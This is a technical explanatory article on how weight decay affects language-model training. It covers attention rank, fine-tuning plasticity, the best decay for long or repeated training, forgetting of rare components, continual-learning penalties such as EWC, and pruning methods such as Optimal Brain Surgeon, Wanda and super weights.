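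The two studies disagree about what a decay of 0.1 does, and part of the reason is probably the length of training. Over a whole run, the amount of shrinking depends on

total decay = λ · η · number of steps

where η is the learning rate. With λ at 0.1 and η at its peak value, total decay was about 10 in the runs by Kobayashi and colleagues, which took roughly 103,000 steps. It was about 0.6 in the OLMo-2 runs at 20 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 14,300 larger steps at a lower learning rate. Even with λ at 1.0, the OLMo-2 model received only about half as much total decay as the smaller model did at 0.1.

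Total decay can't fully explain the differences in rank, however. Han and colleagues also measured the published OLMo-2 model of the same size, which had far more training, and found its attention matrices nearly full-rank. With a weight decay of 0.1, their own models trained on 140 tokens per parameter had a lower rank than both OLMo-2 and their models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They suspect the cause was the learning-rate schedule, which held the rate steady for most of the run instead of lowering it gradually.

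### Worse predictions before fine-tuning, better results after it

Developers usually choose the decay that gives the lowest loss at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, which means training them further on particular tasks, and compared the results. For six sets of problems that require step-by-step reasoning, the best pretraining decay was often higher than the loss had suggested:

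| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The experiments covered only three weight decay values for the largest model (0, 0.1 and 1.0), so the best value could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0, or higher.

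The longer OLMo-2 runs give the clearest sign that decay can remove something useful. Before fine-tuning, both the validation loss and the average accuracy on five tests of language understanding and common sense were worse at a decay of 1.0:

| Decay | Validation loss | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

But after fine-tuning on the reasoning problems, the models with decays of 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better than the model with 0.1. Han and colleagues call this ability to learn from further training plasticity. At 20 tokens per parameter, the higher decay did not lower accuracy on the same five tests, where OLMo-2 scored 50% with a decay of 1.0 and 49% with 0.1.

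Higher pretraining decay still gave better results when the researchers varied the learning rate, decay and batch size used in fine-tuning, a test that covered two of the datasets and 216 fine-tuned models. However, some of the more adaptable models lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

It is less clear why decay makes a model more adaptable. With higher decay, a linear classifier could more easily identify the sentiment or topic of a text from the model's internal state, so the model may have had less to learn during fine-tuning. The lower attention rank and a smaller gap between training and validation loss are other possible explanations. Han and colleagues stress that all of these explanations rest on correlations. Their experiments show that decay causes the improvement, but they don't show which of these properties is responsible, because decay changed them all at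 once.

Sager and colleagues found that nearly unused neurons in their arithmetic networks sped up learning of a related task. Weakened attention directions might give a language model similar spare capacity, but the rank measurements can't distinguish this from the other explanations.

### Were the weakened directions useful?

If weak directions contribute little, deleting them from a trained model should do little damage. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this in image, speech and language networks, including a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. At points throughout training, he removed either the top or the bottom half of the singular values from every weight matrix except the last. Removing the bottom half, which correspond to the weaker directions, had little effect on the loss, even without retraining.

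*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) measures how much perplexity rises when a tenth of the singular values is removed from one type of matrix. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity most in every type. In the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily from the largest tenth to the smallest, as we would expect if weight decay in attention weakens the least useful directions first. But in the feed-forward layers, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle.

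A small singular value can matter because its effect on the output also depends on how strongly the corresponding input pattern varies. For example, a singular value of 0.1 applied to an input pattern of typical size 50 gives an output of size 5, while a singular value of 2 applied to a pattern of typical size 1 gives an output of size 2. *Small Singular Values Matter* found that the singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values tend to line up with the patterns along which the model's internal signals vary most.

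Such a direction is efficient, so weight decay shrinks it relatively little. In the single-matrix formula η/(κ + β), the penalty β has almost no effect when the input variance κ is large. Deleting the smallest singular values after training would remove this direction first, whereas weight decay during training would tend to keep it. Deleting directions from a trained model is therefore an imperfect test of what weight decay removes.

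A language model's final layer contains the unembedding, the matrix that converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reviews Cancedda's measurements of the 5% of the unembedding's directions with the smallest singular values. Removing these directions from the last layer's internal state raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. The paper also describes a version of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are similar. Removing the smallest 10% of each layer's singular values harmed this model as much as removing the second-largest 10%.

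Yunis's results don't contradict these findings. He compared the bottom half of directions with the top half, and the bottom half can matter much less overall while still containing a few important directions. The rank needed also varied between his networks. He trained most of them, including the transformer, with AdamW at weight decays of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. Higher decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices, and moderate decay sometimes improved performance. Too much decay made the weights collapse towards zero, and the amount that caused this differed between networks.

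Some of the lost rank may have supported memorisation. When Yunis trained image and speech networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, their middle layers ended with a higher rank than with the true labels. For an image classifier with ten classes, losing that extra rank would probably do no harm. He suggests language modelling may be different, because a model has to remember many rare words, and a low-rank solution may not hold them all.

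The attention experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues is still the most direct evidence on whether what weight decay removes is useful, because it changed the decay only where the rank was measured and let the rest of the model adjust. It suggests that the strength lost between decays of 0 and 0.1 wasn't needed, and that further weakening did raise the loss, but only very slightly. The change in loss can't be attributed to rank alone, because decay also changes how far each training step moves the weights.

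### Decay as a change in the learning rate

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that this effect on the training steps explains why decay helps language models. By keeping the weights small, decay increases the effective learning rate, the size of a step relative to the weights. For Adam it is approximately

η / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. They argue that this describes transformers reasonably well even though their layers aren't fully scale-invariant.

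They tested the idea on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on web text. First they recorded the effective learning rate in runs with weight decays of 0.1 and 0.3. Then they trained models with no decay, adjusting the ordinary learning rate at every step to reproduce those values. The loss followed the same course as it had with decay throughout training.

The timing of the benefit also fits this explanation. Training loss was higher with decay than without it for much of the run, and became lower only near the end. A large effective learning rate lets a model move away from its random starting weights faster, but it also makes the weights fluctuate more. As the learning rate falls late in training, the fluctuations shrink and the faster progress shows in the loss. The final training loss was lower with decay, and the gap between training and validation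 loss was already close to zero without it. If decay helped mainly by limiting what the model could fit, we would expect a higher training loss and a smaller gap.

Weight decay kept training stable in bfloat16, a format developers often use that stores numbers with fewer digits than the standard float32. Runs that matched the effective learning rate without decay worked in float32 but broke down in bfloat16. In another test with a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay failed late in training and never recovered, while runs with decay stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the failures but slowed training.

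This account is compatible with the fall in attention rank. The penalty directly lowers the singular values of a matrix product, which a larger learning rate doesn't do. D'Angelo and colleagues matched the loss, but models with the same loss can have different ranks. Their result suggests that the lower loss in their runs didn't require a penalty on rank, since a model trained without one reached it too. The simplest reading of both results is that weight decay lowers the loss mostly through the effective learning rate, and that the directions it removes from the attention heads are ones the model doesn't need.

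The optimisation account does not fully explain the results of Han and colleagues. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between training and validation loss shrank steadily as decay increased, so decay reduced overfitting even though the models saw each text only once. Models with similar pretraining losses also differed after fine-tuning, so similar losses don't guarantee that two models have learned the same things or will adapt equally well.

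### The best decay for long training

The best value of λ falls as training gets longer, as the OLMo-2 models showed. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, worked out how quickly. They trained hundreds of language models on between 20 and 1,280 tokens per parameter and found that the best total decay grows roughly with the square root of that ratio. If the model, batch size and learning rate stay the same, the number of steps grows in direct proportion to the number of tokens. The best λ therefore follows

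λ_best ∝ 1 / √(tokens per parameter)

Going from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter should divide the best λ by about 2.6, from OLMo-2's 0.6 to about 0.23. Han and colleagues found 0.1 better than 0.3 but tested nothing in between, so their result roughly fits the rule. The match can't be exact because the two sets of runs used different learning-rate schedules.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found the same pattern in models with 124 million parameters. A weight decay of 0.5 beat 0.1 in most runs, except at the longest training length of 16.8 billion tokens (about 135 tokens per parameter).

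Under the rule from *Power Lines*, a model trained on seven times as many tokens should use a lower λ but receive about 2.6 times as much total decay, spread over seven times as many steps. Each step then shrinks a component less, so smaller updates from the data are enough to keep it. This may be why a decay of 1.0 did so much more damage at 140 tokens per parameter than at 20, although the experiments can't distinguish the removal of components from less efficient training.

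Tuning the weight decay coefficient λ usually changes the loss very little. Bergsma and colleagues compared the best λ with the default of 0.1 at eight batch sizes, using a model with 610 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The best λ lowered the loss by between 0 and 0.032, with the largest reduction at the largest batch size.

### The best decay for repeated text

When developers have more computing power than text, they can train on the same text several times, and much stronger decay then becomes useful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together:

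| Parameters | Passes through the text | Best decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With the usual decay of 0.1, the loss on new text rose after too many passes, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. When decay was tuned, each larger model did better than the last. The decay values aren't directly comparable with those for single-pass training, because decay had much less time to act. Eight passes through this dataset amount to only 1.6 billion tokens, whereas the Llama-2 model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion.

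The improvement can be large. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens of repeated text. Its validation loss was 3.88 when they tuned the number of passes over the text and used a weight decay of 0.1. The loss fell to 3.42 when they also tuned the weight decay and learning rate. They then added a second form of regularisation, training the model to also predict text with some input tokens hidden. This lowered the loss by only 0.006 to 0.03, depending on model size.

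Because Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tuned several settings together, their results don't isolate the effect of decay. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the learning rate and batch size fixed and compared decays of 0.1 and 1.0. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, repeating text adds an overfitting cost of

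P · R · N / U

to the loss, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and P a constant estimated from the runs. A decay of 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. By this formula, a model could make about 3.3 times as many extra passes for the same overfitting cost.

But stronger decay isn't always better. Lovelace and colleagues use their formula to predict the amount of computation above which a decay of 1.0 works better than the usual setting. Below that amount, overfitting is too small a problem to justify the stronger penalty.

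These results show that decay can act as a regulariser in language models, at least when the text repeats, but they don't show that it works by deleting the components that memorise. In image classifiers trained for many passes, D'Angelo and colleagues found that networks with the same final weight size and training loss could have different error rates on new images, depending on the learning rate used earlier in training. They argue that decay combined with a large learning rate keeps the training loss from reaching zero, so the weights keep fluctuating, and that these fluctuations lead training towards solutions that work better on new images. Strong decay might reduce overfitting in language models in the same way, without removing particular components.

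Kim and colleagues found one sign that the strongest decay also suppresses something useful. They separately trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text and averaged their raw scores for each possible next token. Compared with the best settings for a single model, less decay and more passes over the text made each model overfit more, but lowered the estimated loss of a very large group from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that the overfitted models learn different features of the text. If so, a feature that adds too much error to a single model may be worth keeping in a group, where the models' errors average out.

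## What happens to a component that is rarely needed?

Some components are rarely needed but valuable when they are, such as the ability to read a language that makes up a tiny share of the training text. Weight decay shrinks a component's weights at every training step, but training examples counteract the shrinkage only when they use the component. In theory, such a penalty can therefore remove a component no matter how much it helps on the few inputs that need it. In language models, new learning usually overwrites unused abilities before decay alone would have removed them.

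### Decay through disuse

If the training data never use a component, the loss gradient on its weights is zero and only the decay is left. If r is the learning rate times λ, the size of a weight after t steps is

w_t = (1 − r)^t · w_0 ≈ e^(−rt) · w_0

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, r is 0.00003 and the half-life is about 23,000 steps. If the component's output depends on two weights multiplied together, both weights shrink, so the output halves in about 11,600 steps and falls to 0.25% of its original size after 100,000.

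Unlike ungrokking, this kind of loss can happen without a competing circuit. It is also gradual, so a component can recover from what is left of it if examples that use it reappear in the training data early enough.

Some weights in language models do go completely unused during training. The input embedding is a table with one row of weights for each token, and a row receives a gradient only when its token appears. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, continued training several published models on 40 million tokens of new text, mostly Korean. In the five models with separate input and output tables, between 35% and 51% of the input table's weights never received a gradient. But the training was too short for weight decay to shrink these weights much. At a learning rate of 0.0001, which suited most of these models, weight decay takes about 69,000 steps to halve an unused row.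 Training on 40 million tokens would include that many steps only if each batch contained fewer than 600 tokens.

### How long an update lasts

The same shrinking applies to everything a network learns. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrite AdamW's step as

w_new = (1 − r) · w_old + r · (−u / λ)

where u is the rescaled gradient. Each step replaces a small fraction r of the weight with the newest update, so the weight is a moving average of recent updates. Its time scale is 1/r steps, or about 33,000 with the settings above. An update that old has 37% of its original effect left.

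A network can keep what it learned from an old update even as the update itself fades. For example, a language model learns basic grammar early, and when decay weakens that knowledge, the model's predictions get worse and new gradients rebuild it. New gradients don't rebuild a component that the model doesn't need for later data.

Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which also slows the decay. The share of an update that remains at the end is approximately e^(−λS), where S is the sum of the learning rates in all later steps. The table compares a constant learning rate of 0.0003 with one that falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero, over 100,000 steps with λ = 0.1. The last column multiplies the share that remains by the learning rate at the time of the update, expressed as a fraction of the peak rate.

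| When the update happens | Share kept, constant rate | Share kept, falling rate | Final effect, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 22% | 0.22 |
| A quarter of the way | 11% | 43% | 0.32 |
| Halfway | 22% | 69% | 0.34 |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 91% | 0.23 |

The latest updates have the most effect if the learning rate is constant, but if it falls during training, updates near the middle have the most, because late updates are small and early ones have had longer to decay. A component that stops being used in the last quarter of a run with a falling rate loses only about 9% of its weight to decay.

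Wang and Aitchison also found that the best time scale, measured in passes through the training data, changed little with the size of the dataset. If the time scale is one pass, the effect of an example that appears once per pass falls to 37% of its original size by the time the example appears again.

### The effect of rarity

A component that the data use occasionally does receive gradients, but the loss averages them over all inputs. The threshold formulas depend on two such averages, the input variance κ and the covariance η. Suppose a component's input is zero except on a fraction p of the examples, where the variance is κ₁ and the covariance η₁. The averages over all examples are then

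κ = p · κ₁ and η = p · η₁

The component's best strength without a penalty, η/κ, doesn't depend on p. But with two weight matrices, the component survives only if η is above the penalty β, which now means

p > β / η₁

A component can therefore fall below the threshold simply because it is rarely needed. The same is true in deeper networks, because both thresholds are also proportional to p when there are three or more matrices.

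For example, let κ₁ and η₁ both be 1, so that the component at full strength lowers the squared error by 1 on each input that uses it. With β at 0.01, the results are:

| Inputs that use the component | Strength, one matrix | Strength, two matrices | Fall in error on those inputs, two matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
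| 1% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

A component needed on 1% of inputs could lower the average error by 0.01, yet the two-matrix network deletes it. A common component that lowers the error by 0.01 on every input contributes the same amount in total, but it survives at 90% of its full strength if its variance is 1 and its covariance is 0.1. The common component survives because it needs a strength of only 0.1 to achieve this reduction, while the rare one needs a strength of 1.

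The calculation makes the same assumptions as the threshold formulas, such as a linear network and plain gradient descent, and also assumes that nothing else uses the component's weights. Taken literally, it implies that the default decay of 0.1 (a β of 0.05) would delete this component if fewer than one input in 20 used it, but language models retain many facts that appear far less often than that.

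One reason is probably AdamW, which divides a weight's average gradient by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. If nearly every batch contains a few of the rare inputs, their rarity shrinks both numbers equally and cancels out. With batches of a million tokens, even a component used on one token in 100,000 is used about ten times per batch. If only one batch in 100 uses the component, the average gradient falls a hundredfold but √v only tenfold, so the average update is still about a tenth of its usual size.

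As with singular directions, a component that shares its weights with common functions loses this protection, and its push is again proportional to p. But the common functions may keep those weights from decaying, which can protect the parts of a rare ability that overlap with common ones.

### How language models forget benchmark questions

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how long language models retain text that no longer appears in training. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text, repeating each between 4 and 144 times, and held out 10,000 other questions. The difference in accuracy between the two sets shows how much a model has retained.

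The models remembered a lot when trained on 20 tokens per parameter. One with 124 million parameters answered 42% of unseen questions correctly, 48% of those it had seen 4 times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times.

To measure forgetting, they trained a model of the same size and inserted the questions only during the second block of 2.5 billion tokens. After one more block without the questions, the model still did better on all the sets it had seen. After five more blocks the advantage was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

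A larger model also forgot what it had learned. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks four times each. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 further training steps on ordinary text, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

They then tested the effect of decay by continuing the small model's training with four values of λ. Stronger decay made the model forget faster. To follow the forgetting, they had to train for about 120 steps with the strongest decay and 62,500 steps when λ was 0.1. In all four runs, the model forgot faster than decay alone would have shrunk the old updates. Models also forgot when there was no decay.

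If forgetting is always at least this fast, the decay formula gives a rough minimum for forgetting in models too large to experiment on. Bordt and colleagues estimate that the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, they estimate that this happened to the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also concludes that specific early batches have little influence on the final weights. Early data can still matter indirectly by affecting the course of later training.

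These results concern individual questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings or unique personal details at a different speed. A general skill may also last longer if the model uses parts of it on other text.

### Overwriting by new data

A network can forget faster than weight decay alone would cause, because new gradients also change the weights that held the old knowledge. In one run, Bordt and colleagues replaced new text with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens, and forgetting levelled off before it was complete. Weight decay doesn't depend on whether the text is new, so this suggests that learning new material causes much of the forgetting.

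Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied memorised passages in Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints. They split the change in a passage's loss into the effects of the passage itself, the other training text and weight decay. For passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, the other text and weight decay both tended to raise the loss, mainly through the lower layers, and repeated training on the passage had to offset the increase.

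For memorised passages that appeared five times or fewer, other text had almost no effect on average, and the effect of decay in the lower layers faded to nearly zero in the second half of training. A rare memory can therefore last if other learning doesn't disturb the weights that store it. But the researchers selected only passages that the finished model could still recite, which excluded any rare passages that other text had overwritten. Other text also had little effect on passages the model hadn't memorised, so a lack of interference alone doesn't explain memorisation. Both other text and decay did less damage in the larger models.

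Eichin and colleagues only approximated the training process. They simulated single training steps at saved checkpoints, left out Adam's running average of past gradients, and estimated the average of squared gradients from other samples.

In the Korean experiments, overwriting contributed far more to forgetting than decay did. Turning decay off barely changed forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and in Pythia-410M the difference was within the variation between runs. Much of the damage was in the output embedding, the table the model uses to score each possible next token. In five of the six models tested, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting. Freezing the corresponding input weights removed almost none.

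The two tables differ because an absent token still gets a gradient in the output table. At every position, the model gives each wrong token a small probability, and training pushes that token's score down. A token that never appears in the new text gets no upward push. Its gradients are tiny but consistent, so Adam enlarges them into nearly full-size steps. English words that are absent from Korean text therefore become less and less likely, although the new data contains no evidence that their old weights were wrong.

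Han, Song and Park reduced this drift by raising Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output table only, which cut a typical weight's step there to less than a thousandth of its former size. This removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight models, generally without reducing what they learned from the Korean text. Small steps help here because the rows have nothing useful to learn from the new text, whereas they were harmful in the small transformer because the neurons that ε left out of use needed to learn.

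### Using the component again

The most direct protection is to include some of the old data in later training, which is known as replay. It requires only that the old data are available and cover the abilities worth keeping. In one test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using old data for 1% of the training text reduced forgetting by 28%, and combining this with the higher ε reduced it by 80%. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that replay significantly reduced forgetting, whereas tuning weight decay had only a small and noisy effect on the loss for the new task.

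Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered a repeated question best when its appearances were spread evenly through training, even compared with questions concentrated near the end. *When to Review* (2026) deliberately spaces examples using a scheduling method from flashcard software, and estimates how well a model remembers an example from the model's perplexity on it.

### Decaying towards the pretrained weights

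Without old data, developers can change the point towards which the weights decay. L2-SP, short for "starting point", replaces the usual penalty with

(λ/2) · Σ (w_i − w_i*)²

where w_i* is the weight's value before the new training. An unused weight now stays at its pretrained value instead of shrinking to zero. The penalty treats a change in any weight as equally harmful, so it also restrains the weights that the new task needs to change.

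Han, Song and Park tested a penalty of this kind on Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared it with raising ε:

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in learning of Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 11.2% | −1.3% |
| Penalty, λ = 30 | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| Higher ε for the embedding table | 69.5% | +0.4% |

The penalty preserved old abilities, but protecting them well reduced new learning by about a seventh. The penalty also can't restore a component that was lost before the new training began.

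### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own penalty:

(λ/2) · Σ F_i · (w_i − w_i*)²

F_i is the weight's Fisher information. Engineers usually estimate it by taking the gradient of the log-probability of each correct answer in old data, squaring it and averaging over the examples. EWC penalises changes to a weight more when its F_i is larger, and leaves it free to change when F_i is near zero. If every F_i were 1, EWC would be the same as L2-SP. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that Fisher weighting worked significantly better than equal weighting on image tasks.

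Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, tested EWC on a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it on Lithuanian web text and estimated F_i from MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, because they didn't have the original training data. Without EWC, the model's accuracy dropped significantly and it lost much of its ability to solve school mathematics problems, an ability the Lithuanian text didn't exercise. With λ above a million, it kept that ability. EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks and improved the Lithuanian results on five of seven. With λ above about 10¹¹, the model hardly changed.

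The study didn't compare EWC with other methods, and one of the seven benchmarks was MMLU itself. EWC also takes more computation. *When to Review* used it as a comparison for small image models but not in its main language-model experiments, where such penalties take significantly more compute.

EWC has the same problem with rarity as the survival threshold, because F_i is also an average. If a weight matters on only 1% of the old examples, its F_i is a hundredth of what it would be if it mattered as much on all of them. Engineers can correct for this by including more examples of a rare ability, but only if they know the ability exists. Pruning methods that score weights on sample text have the same problem.

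Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies another weakness. An example that the model already answers confidently has a small gradient, so it adds little to F_i, but the model can still forget it later. With two possible answers, an example answered correctly with 99% probability adds 1/2,500 as much as one answered with 50%, if the weights affect both equally. Mozer and Smolensky's slope measure similarly underrated the neuron that handled fifteen of sixteen cases.

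Wiest's version of EWC divides out most of this difference. In a test with settings chosen in advance on separate data, it raised accuracy on a sequence of image tasks by 2.0 percentage points. On a sequence of language tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, it did about as well as ordinary EWC.

Another variant gives extra weight to old examples whose gradients point in directions that earlier examples didn't cover, which should help with unusual abilities. In an earlier comparison that reported each method at its best settings, this variant scored 0.627 on language tasks, against 0.597 for ordinary EWC and 0.576 with no protection. However, Wiest notes that a weight can still be important for a small group of inputs without this showing in any single average, and that reweighting the examples can't recover this information once they have been averaged.

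## Does compressing a trained model remove parts that matter?

Compression can remove parts that matter, often with little change in the average score. Engineers decide which weights to delete by estimating how much each one contributes. The easiest estimate to compute, the weight's size, is unreliable. Deleting one particular weight out of billions can leave a language model unable to write a sentence, while deleting thousands of larger ones does little harm. Storing weights less precisely usually does less damage than deleting them. Recalling rare facts and solving hard reasoning problems are often among the first abilities lost, although the order varies between models.

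### Estimating the damage before a deletion

Measuring every weight's total contribution directly would take a separate test for each one. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived an estimate that takes about as much computation as a gradient. If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by approximately

g · δ + ½ · h · δ²

where g is the slope of the loss and h is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. Once training has converged, the slope is close to zero and the first term drops out. Deleting a weight w means a change of δ = −w, so the expected rise in loss is

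score = ½ · h · w²

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone. This gives the same order as the curvature-based score, which is half the curvature times the size squared, only if every weight has the same curvature. Suppose weight P has size 0.1 and curvature 100, and weight Q has size 1 and curvature 0.1. P scores 0.5 and Q scores 0.05. Magnitude pruning would delete P because it is smaller, and do ten times as much damage as deleting Q.

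The score assumes that the loss follows a quadratic curve as a weight is reduced to zero, and that deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of their separate effects. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights, the predicted loss agreed well with the measured loss for about the first 800 deletions. After that, the measured loss was higher than predicted. By retraining the network, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no change in error.

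Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that damage adds up. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix of curvatures, H, which also records how a change in one weight alters the slope for another. After each deletion it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Its score for weight q is

score = w_q² / (2 · [H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the weight's own entry in the inverse of H.

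The difference matters most when weights duplicate each other. Suppose two weights of size 1 have nearly the same effect, each has a curvature of 10, and the Hessian entry linking them is 9. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting either one would raise the loss by 5. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one, raises the other to 1.9, and estimates that the loss would rise by 0.95. Deleting both without adjusting other weights would raise the loss by 19, although their separate Optimal Brain Damage scores add up to 10.

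Retraining can't always repair the damage from deleting the wrong weight. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights on exclusive-or, a task in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. The network could no longer learn the task after losing the weight selected by magnitude pruning or Optimal Brain Damage, but it made no errors, even without retraining, after losing the one selected by Optimal Brain Surgeon.

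Weight decay can leave many unnecessary weights in a network. On three logic problems, networks trained with weight decay had 58, 39 and 39 weights. The pruning method Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced these to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy.

### Why weight decay makes size a better guide

Weight decay changes the sizes themselves. For a bowl-shaped loss, it multiplies each weight by h / (h + λ), as in the Krogh and Hertz formula, so weights with low curvature shrink most. With λ at 1, P and Q change as follows:

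| | Weight P | Weight Q |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 100 | 0.1 |
| Size without decay | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rise in loss if deleted | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Size with decay | 0.099 | 0.091 |
| Rise in loss if deleted after decay | 0.5 | 0.009 |

Magnitude pruning would now correctly delete Q. With λ at 0.1, however, Q would still have a size of 0.5, and pruning would still delete P.

Decay also changes the score. When training with decay settles, the slope of the original loss isn't zero but −λw, so the first term in the estimate no longer drops out. The rise in loss from deleting a weight becomes

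(½h + λ) · w²

If λ is much larger than the curvatures, this is roughly λw² for every weight, and ranking weights by size gives the right order. But decay that strong has already caused most of the increase in loss before pruning begins. Shrinking Q from 1 to 0.091 raised the loss by 0.041, leaving only 0.009 of Q's original contribution for pruning to remove.

Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, found a similar trade-off in VGG9-lite, a small image classifier. They trained it on photographs from ten classes with weight decay strengths of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, then deleted weights without retraining. Stronger decay made magnitude pruning (deleting the smallest weights) substantially more effective, but typically lowered accuracy and required much more training. In larger networks, magnitude pruning often emptied an entire layer,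 because typical weight sizes can differ between layers. Concentrated networks like those Sager and colleagues trained with coupled decay are also easier to prune by size.

Weight decay can also do the pruning itself. Tessier, Gripon and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Efficient Neural Network Pruning*, applied extra decay only to the weights that magnitude pruning would delete at that point in training. The extra decay grew exponentially until deleting the targeted weights caused no further drop in performance. A weight that grew large enough to leave the targeted group no longer received the extra decay and could recover. In their tests, this worked significantly better than standard methods when few weights were to remain, which fits the idea that gradual pruning gives a network more chance to keep useful weights.

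### Scores that take the input into account

The full curvature matrix of a large language model is far too big to compute, so engineers usually treat each layer separately and try to preserve its output. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a method of this kind called Wanda. It scores a weight by

score = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input that the weight multiplies, measured on sample text. Deleting the weight changes the layer's output by w · x, so the square of the score is the total squared change over the sample. Optimal Brain Damage gives the same order if it uses this squared change as its loss.

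Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its input. A weight of 0.02 with an input of size 100 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5, so Wanda would delete the second weight, whereas magnitude pruning would delete the first. SparseGPT, another common method, also adjusts the remaining weights in the layer, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does.

*Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning consistently gave the highest perplexity, and the researchers dropped it from the rest of their study. Wanda and SparseGPT kept perplexity close to the original for most models, but Wanda raised Falcon 7B's from 19.93 to 85.68.

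The sample text affects which weights survive, because an input that is large only on text missing from the sample gets a low score. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reviews an argument that, for models trained to reason step by step, the model's own reasoning is a better sample than ordinary text.

### Weights a model can't lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that some language models depend on a single weight. They deleted it from Llama-7B and compared the damage with that from deleting the 7,000 largest other weights:

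| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Delete 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Delete the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Delete the super weight, restore its main effect | 50.1% | 721 |

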